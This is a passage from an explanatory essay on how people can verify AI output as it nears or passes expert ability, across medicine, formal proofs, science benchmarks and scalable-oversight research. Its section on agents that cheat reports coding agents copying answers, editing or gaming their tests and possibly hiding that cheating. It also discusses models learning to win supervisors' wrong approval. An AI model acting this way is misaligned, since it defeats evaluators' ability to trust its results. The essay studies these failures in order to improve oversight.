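Experts who rely on a system for long enough may become worse at catching its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

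In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date determined whether it was on or off. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

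Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Much of this increase came because Poland's screening programme was suspended in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.

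There are other reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. The rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although chance could explain that difference. This pattern could come from a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, but it could also come from a change in the patients. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the average number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

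In a reply to critics, three of the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. If the effect is real, trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate the benefit, because doctors used to the software would do worse in the comparison group.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if they can no longer manage when the software fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Both seem worthwhile even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong, since a hospital could not otherwise know how well its doctors would cope without the software.

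### Dividing the cases instead

If experts often change a system's right answers to wrong ones, a hospital can let the system decide some cases alone and send the rest to experts. In MASAI, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues) describes CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to use the AI's answer alone and when to defer to clinicians.

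For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct diagnosis, but not the image. It estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the score. For example, if the AI was wrong for 20% of past patients with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and clinicians were wrong for 8%, CoDoC would send new patients with scores in that range to clinicians. If the AI was wrong for 0.3% of past patients with scores below 0.1 and clinicians for 1%, CoDoC would accept the AI's answer for new patients in that range. Because CoDoC works from the scores, a hospital can add it to an existing product without changing the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer*.

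In a simulation on archived British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with a third to settle disagreements, while missing no more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting "hypothetical". The clinicians made their decisions when they were reading every mammogram, and they might behave differently if they saw only the difficult ones. A new scanner that shifted the AI's scores could also make the rule CoDoC learned wrong.

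Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they calculated the best way to assign their own cases. Most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams that divided the work also tended to do better, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

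Dividing cases means that nobody checks the ones the system decides alone. If the system gives a very low score to an obvious tumour, its answer becomes final, even though almost any radiologist would have seen the mistake.

### How much protection expert review gives

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions and changed 17.7% of right ones to wrong answers. According to the formula at the start of this section, review at those rates improves a system only if its accuracy is below 72%. It would reduce a system's accuracy from 95% to about 80%. Radiologists would probably overrule such a good system less often, but they might then also catch fewer of its mistakes.

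*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in routine practice as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Patients' mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

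A hospital could test how well its radiologists check an AI system by occasionally showing them wrong answers, mixed in with right ones, on old scans with a known diagnosis. This would measure how many mistakes they catch and how many right answers they reject, neither of which can be determined from a low rejection rate alone.

A doctor who lowers a system's average accuracy by sometimes overruling right answers may still be worth involving if they stop a rare mistake that would kill someone. Most of these experiments counted errors without weighing the harm each would do, and they were too small to include many rare disasters, so they provide little evidence about this kind of protection. They do show that an expert's approval is weak evidence that a stronger system is right, especially when the expert has seen the same image and already knows the system's answer.

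## General models on tasks with an outside check

General models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, now do work that experts struggle to grade. Most of GPT-6 Astra's apparent mistakes on a set of unpublished physics problems turned out to be errors in the physicists' own answers (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

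Some of this work can be checked without relying on an expert's opinion of the answer, as AlphaFold's predictions could be. A computer can check a proof, and a laboratory can test a claim about an enzyme. Forecasters eventually learn what happened, and doctors often learn what was wrong with a patient.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In a formal proof, every step follows from the rules of logic or from something already proved, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. People used to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof about the densest way to pack spheres took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof was written for Lean, the most popular proof assistant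 among mathematicians.

People can trust 13 million lines of argument without following them because Lean checks each step the same way, whether a student or a system far beyond any mathematician wrote it. Lean can have bugs, and it has had one that could have let a false proof through. But other programs can re-check the same proof, and they are unlikely to have the same bug.

The larger risk is that the computer has checked a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a team wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, but writes the formal statement as "for any number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2." This is much easier to prove, because p and q can be the same prime. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the team would have proved only that there are infinitely many primes.

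A mistake that makes a formal statement false is less dangerous than one that makes it too weak, because people would soon notice that they couldn't prove the false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to check

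In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company described its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

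Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, reviewed the Yang–Mills proof. In early November Douglas and colleagues were still checking that its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and that the formal and informal versions agreed. They reported the outcome on 25 November.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault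 that proof checkers don't detect.

Expert judgement was still needed, but for a much smaller job. The committee had to decide what a theorem about Yang–Mills theory should say, which people can do even if they could not have found the proof. The committee also had an advantage over the panels that label retinal photographs, because once it had written a stricter test, a computer could apply it without error.

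OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume so.

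Checking the statement can be a big job in itself. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, which is quite good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

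Papers without a formal proof have to rely on reviewers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that checks ordinary written proofs for mistakes, found significant ones in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

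An expert can usually confirm a mistake once it is pointed out, even one they would never have found alone. A review that finds nothing is much less informative. The *Notes* describe an AI-assisted manuscript in which OSVerify caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

### An enzyme system found by Claude

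In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that the new system's function was still unknown in early October.

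A database search can show that some genes exist and resemble known ones. To find out what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them and see how they act on DNA, RNA or living cells. This can take much longer than 21 hours, and the first experiments may test for the wrong activity. Protein structure prediction was unusually easy to check because CASP's organisers could use experiments that laboratories were already doing, while a new enzyme system needs experiments designed for it.

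No experiment can show whether the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team could not read them (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

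If two groups reached the same result independently, the enzyme system is more likely to be real. But if the Copenhagen work influenced the search, the result is weaker evidence of what Claude can discover alone. Laboratory tests, though good evidence about the enzymes, would therefore be poor evidence of the model's ability.

### Coding agents that predict protein structures

Dream-Folding-Bench, released in December 2026, uses completed laboratory experiments. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the amino acid sequences of proteins from CASP16. The agents had a fixed time to predict the position of every atom and could not use a specialised neural network such as AlphaFold.

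Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. The agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 when the databases held a close relative of the protein, but averaged less than half its score when a search found no match. Much of their success therefore came from finding a good template and adapting it.

The agents also lacked a good way to tell which of their attempts was better. Rosetta (a modelling program) and a traditional force field are common tools that estimate a structure's stability from the forces between its atoms. When Zheng's team used them to choose between two attempts by the same agent, they did barely better than chance. The experimental structure can show which attempt is better, but someone using an agent on a new protein won't have one. AlphaFold's confidence scores are more useful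 here because they help predict its errors.

CASP16 was a blind test for its original contestants in 2024, but agents released in 2026 may have been trained on some of the answers. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that general models' success on proteins comes from memorization.

Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. The latest Claude models could predict it, but not after Tu had shuffled the sequence. Models from other companies showed no sign of this ability. The Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no close relative among earlier proteins.

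The models can't have memorised those 56 proteins, so they must have learned patterns that carry over to new ones, as specialised protein models do. But Tu's test used sequences, and a model could continue a sequence correctly without being able to predict how the protein folds. A fair test of folding would use structures that become public after the model's release, as CASP does.

Keeping the test data secret only partly solves the problem of leaks. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, had coding agents rebuild published biology tools from limited descriptions, without internet access, and scored the results on data the agents had not seen. The agents did well on some tools, but the study found moderate evidence of memorisation, which varied between agents. Good scores on secret data show that a rebuilt tool works, but not whether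 the agent designed it or remembered its code.

### When a good fit is not enough

Checking against measurements may also test too little. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked 14 models to use real data to find formulas for 118 scientific problems. They scored each formula on how well it predicted data the model had not seen and on how many scientific requirements it met, such as behaving sensibly at extreme values.

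The two scores were only weakly related. When two models' formulas for the same problem were compared, the one that fitted the data better was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula, which a researcher looking only at the predictions would have preferred, contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

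The requirements make the scoring depend on expert opinion again, because they came from published papers and another language model judged whether each formula met them. That model agreed with the majority of five human experts at a kappa of 0.82, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A correct law would still lose marks if it broke a mistaken requirement.

The researchers also tested for memorisation by asking the models to write down the best published formula from the variable names alone. All 14 models could do this for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. In a separate test, the researchers altered the published laws and built a simulator for each new version, on which the models could run experiments of their choice. The altered laws had never been published, so no model could recall them. On a scale where 50 means finding only the published part of a law and 100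 means finding all of the altered one, GPT-6 averaged 72 and the next best model 59.

A simulator gives quick, certain answers, but only about an invented world. A model that does well in one has shown that it can plan and interpret experiments, but it may still fail in a laboratory where instruments drift and nobody knows which variables matter.

As with protein structures, models often failed to pick their best attempt. The weaker models produced formulas as good as those of the leading models, but then submitted worse ones. If an outside check is practical to run on every attempt, researchers can therefore use it to choose the answer as well as to grade the model. They need to keep separate data for the final score, because some attempts will do well on the check by luck.

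### Forecasts that come true or don't

The answer to a question about a future event is hard to leak, since nobody knows it when the model makes its forecast. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

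*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) put questions about future events to language models, members of the public and expert forecasters. The experts clearly beat the best model. By October 2025 the gap had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, gave expert forecasters an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model then tested, 0.101. Much stronger models have appeared since.

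It takes many forecasts to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose a type of event happens 90% of the time. Someone who always says 90% will have an average Brier score of 0.09, and someone who always says 80% will average 0.10. The difference between their scores on a single question has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.06, so they would need to answer about 140 independent questions before the gap was statistically significant. They would need more if the questions were related, such as when many depend on the same election. This method isn't a practical way to check a new model's forecasts of events ten years away, because the results would take too long to arrive.

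Weather forecasts can be checked against outcomes within days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is specialised, not general, but it shows how this check works once AI overtakes the experts. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares its forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and did about as well on their strength.

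The centre's forecasters have used AI models since 2025, so this may be another case of experts doing worse than a system whose advice they can see. However, the comparison covered only part of one season, and repeated forecasts of the same few storms are not independent. A forecast can also get a storm's path right and still be wrong about the flooding, and checking it against the path doesn't test whether a warning led the right people to leave.

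### Patients whose final diagnosis is known

Researchers can test a language model against doctors on old cases in which the diagnosis eventually became clear. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) did this with 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case began with a short summary. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and another language model revealed the findings only on request.

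A system built around OpenAI's o3 model, which has long been superseded, correctly diagnosed 80% of cases, while practising doctors averaged 20%. Its tests also cost about 20% less.

The gap is too large to be luck, but it overstates the lead the system would have in a clinic. The doctors were generalists and could not consult colleagues, books or search engines. The journal chooses instructive cases, which often involve rare diseases. A system that suspects rare diseases too readily would do well on these cases but would order many needless tests for ordinary patients with headaches. The set included no healthy people on whom the system could have raised a false alarm. The cases were also published with their answers, so some could have been in the model's training data, although the team set aside the most recent ones to guard against this.

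Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues avoided several of these problems in one part of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first posted in 2024. They gave an early OpenAI reasoning model and two experienced doctors the written records of fewer than 80 randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing whose they were. Using only what was known when the patient arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it about two-thirds of the time, and the doctors did so about half the time.

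These were ordinary patients whose records had not been published, which makes the result more convincing than a higher score on famous cases. But using only text put the doctors, and not the model, at a disadvantage, because in an emergency department they would also have seen whether the patient was pale or in pain.

In both studies, doctors also supplied the "known" diagnosis. For some patients it rests on a biopsy or a blood culture, but for others it is the explanation the doctors had reached when they stopped looking. If they stopped too early, a model that named the real disease was marked wrong. As with verification bias, longer follow-up would reduce the problem. Neither study can show whether patients would have been better off if their doctors had acted on the model's diagnosis.

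### Agents that cheat on their tests

An image classifier can learn a shortcut, such as the marker that identifies a hospital, but it can't interfere with its own test because it only receives an image and returns a number. A coding agent can open files, run programs and sometimes search the internet, so it may copy any answers it can reach or, if it can edit the test, make it easier.

In their study of scientific laws, Huang and colleagues rejected any submission that encoded the data in the formula, for example as a lookup table. Such a formula can predict well without explaining anything. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed this check on 9.3% of the problems with real data, and GPT-6 failed it on 0.8% (one problem in 118).

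In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The middle column of the table gives its results for five models. The last column illustrates how such rates could affect a test. It assumes that the agent honestly solves 10% of a set of hard tasks, cheats on others at the measured rate, and is never caught.

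| Agent | Runs in which it cheated | Share of its passes that would be false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 86% |

Even a low rate of cheating matters when honest success is rare. If Claude Fable 5.2 honestly solved 80% of the tasks and cheated on 4.1%, only about 5% of its passes would be false. If it honestly solved only 10%, nearly a third would be. The same arithmetic makes most positive results false in screening for a rare disease. The problem is worst on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where people are least able to spot a false answer.

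The rates will differ on other tasks because an agent's chances to cheat depend on the test's setup. Known detection methods may also miss some cheating, so a more capable agent with a lower measured rate might be cheating less or hiding it better.

Some checks are much harder to game than others. Lean lets a file introduce new axioms, so an agent could assume what it was meant to prove. But Lean can also list every axiom a proof depends on, and a reviewer would see the extra one at once. An agent can't change the path of a hurricane it forecasts, but with money or an audience it might be able to influence a share price or a vote. How easily an agent can game a laboratory check depends largely on who runs the experiment. If the agent that proposed an enzyme's function also chooses the test, processes the measurements and writes the report, it has many of the same opportunities to cheat as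 an agent that can edit its own exam. A second laboratory that works from the physical sample can check the claim without relying on the agent's files.

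## General models on tasks that only people can judge

A legal opinion, a literature review or a research plan can often be checked only against other people's judgement, and those people may know less than the model. Evaluators are then in the same position as Gulshan and colleagues, whose only evidence about a retinal photograph was what eight ophthalmologists thought of it. Researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to help people supervise AI output that they could not reliably judge unaided. The tests that experts write for general models already show the need for such methods.

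### Benchmarks with wrong answers

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, and experts then reviewed it.

Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly tends to raise the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps only 190 of the sound questions but nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

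In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published research. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer fully. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two makers, estimated the error rate at 18% in its own check. FutureHouse compared the answers with the literature, not just with model outputs, so its audit could in principle catch mistakes that the models shared.

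*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger audit that covered all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists examined each question, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decisions. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

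Gains that large suggest that the old key had often marked correct answers wrong. But the revisions drew partly on the models' attempts, which could have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Their procedure treated the models' output as supporting evidence, not a substitute for the experts' judgement.

Mathematics benchmarks have had similar problems. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics, were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

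### Audits that looked only at failures

Audits of two coding benchmarks were less complete. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a model solves one when its code passes tests written by programmers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected working solutions or required features the task had not mentioned.

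The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. It cannot show how many of the 362 problems nobody reviewed had tests that were too lenient, because a model that passes a lenient test looks successful. Like re-checking only the cases where a model disagrees with its labels, auditing only failures will mostly find reasons to raise the model's score.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Human engineers judged 249 of them broken, and AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken. This filter did look for lenient tests, but the other 445 tasks did not get the closer review.

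The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of those tasks may have been solvable despite their flaws, and others may have been passable with incomplete work. A model may also have memorized the published solution, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

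### Non-experts supervised by experts

In *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to test oversight while somebody still knows the right answers. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The weaker group tries to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

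In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had participants answer difficult exam questions, and questions about long passages they did not have time to read. Participants who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either people or the model alone.

Many of the medical experiments on AI assistance had the same structure, with ordinary readers using a model while the researchers had a better answer, but their results were less encouraging. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues were no more accurate on average when they saw predictions from a model that outperformed most of them. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot can explain its answers and respond to questions, while the radiologists saw only probabilities. The models of 2022 also made many mistakes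 that a careful layperson could spot, and later models may make fewer of these.

Sandwiching needs a group that knows more than the model, and such groups are getting harder to find. Researchers can create one by giving the markers extra information, as in the IDx-DR trial, where the reading centre had wider photographs than the software did. But this tests whether people can oversee a model that has more information than they do, which may be easier than overseeing one that reasons better.

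### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Burns and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, replaced the non-experts with a small model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a large model on a small model's labels, mistakes included, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

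Large models trained on labels from smaller models usually outperformed these teachers. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at about GPT-2's level recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the same GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. Its training included an added term that let it confidently disagree with its teacher. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training without that term recovered only about 10% of the gap.

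Krause and colleagues had similarly trained their retinal network on ordinary labels and tested it against an adjudicated consensus. In both cases, the model could learn to ignore scattered mistakes in its labels, but not consistent ones.

Later work has produced better methods, though the results vary a lot. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested models on Amazon reviews that differed from those used for training. Its method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several weak models.

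| Weak and strong models | Weak model's accuracy | Strong model, correct labels | Gap recovered, basic method | Gap recovered, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 8B | 68.2% | 72.2% | 11% | 75% |
| Qwen 0.5B and 7B | 66.3% | 70.8% | 30% | 86% |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | 66.3% | 75.7% | 50% | 54% |

The gaps in the first two rows are only about four points, so RAVEN's large percentages there represent gains of three or four points over the weak model. Another way of combining the weak models left the strong model less accurate than its teacher in all three cases.

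*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were closer in size. This is discouraging if people will eventually have to supervise models far more capable than they are, although in the same experiments, larger strong models made better use of weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows an answer, and uses the weak labels only when it doesn't. A classifier trained on one set of science questions partly carried over to other subjects and harder questions.

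Burns and colleagues pointed out an important difference between their experiments and the real problem. A large model may find a small model's mistakes hard to imitate, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. If so, it could learn to give answers that its supervisors would wrongly approve. This would be hard to notice, because calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels, which don't exist for tasks beyond expert ability.

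### Debate and written criticism

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a person who knows less than either. They hoped it would be harder to defend a false claim than to expose one. Adjudication panels also rely on discussion, but their members try to reach agreement rather than win.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether debates between language models help judges answer questions about a story they cannot read. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it, and AI judges did so 76% and 48% of the time.

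These gains are large, but the judges' main disadvantage was that they could not see the text, and verified quotations can make up for much of that. Kenton and colleagues' *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. They also did better with debate than alone when they could not see the text, but the results were mixed on tasks without hidden information. Debate helps less when a judge cannot follow a step in a proof than when the judge only lacks the text.

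A simpler method is to have a model point out possible mistakes. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when given AI-written criticism. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its criticism to criticism written by human programmers 63% of the time, though it sometimes invented bugs.

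Vara's alerts in the PRAIM study worked in much the same way, pointing radiologists to a suspicious area after they had cleared a mammogram. Doctors could then check the alert with a biopsy, but the reader of a criticised essay often has only the essay and the criticism. Model criticism therefore works best for flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm. It offers little protection against a flaw that the critic model shares with the writer.

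### Contradictions that reveal mistakes

A model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, even if nobody knows where. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that a chess engine far stronger than any human gave different evaluations to positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 made forecasts in which a sporting record got worse over time, which is impossible. Another model granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

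If a model answers pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions and contradicts itself on 10% of pairs, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. The true error rate could be far higher, because a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes the check. Gulshan and colleagues chose their eight ophthalmologists for consistency on repeated images. That method had the same limitation, since a doctor who always mistakes dust for a microaneurysm would pass.

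*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) found that models with fewer contradictions also tended to make more accurate forecasts, as measured by Brier score once the events were known. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing forecasters before the outcomes are known. But the relationship could no longer hold if developers trained models to pass the checks. For example, a model that gives 50% to every event and to its opposite never contradicts itself on such pairs, but its forecasts are useless.

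### Labels that only rule answers out

An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such "complementary labels".

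Each question has K possible answers, each in one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer from that field is correct. If the specialist says no, the question gets a complementary label.

A model that answers correctly never chooses the answer that the specialist ruled out. A model that answers wrongly chooses it, on average, once in every K − 1 mistakes, because the specialist was picked at random. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out answer, then:

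estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose 300 questions, each with four possible answers, have complementary labels. The model chooses the ruled-out answer on 20 and avoids it on 280, so q is 0.933 and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%. Specialists caught 20 mistakes, and each mistake had a one in three chance of being caught, so the model probably made about 60.

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one. In this example, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 300 questions with known answers. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary ones, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the model's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many here, and 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and a model that is right 20% of the time.

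Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers, from which they generated the complementary labels. On medical exam questions, GPT-5-nano's estimated accuracy from 300 complementary labels was 92.7%, averaged over three runs, the same as its accuracy on the full dataset. On a set of mathematics questions, another small model's estimated accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 44.2% on the full dataset. Combining ordinary and complementary labels gave steadier results. The team also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the agents it found outperformed hand-designed ones.

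These tests confirm the mathematics, but the simulated specialists never made mistakes. Suppose real specialists wrongly reject the correct answer 10% of the time and make no other errors. With four possible answers, a perfect model would be estimated at about 90% accuracy, and the model with 80% accuracy at 73%. If specialists tend to reject unusual diagnoses in their own field, the method will most underestimate a model that correctly recognises those diagnoses. The method also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, which an open-ended research question rarely has.

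### When the judges are also models

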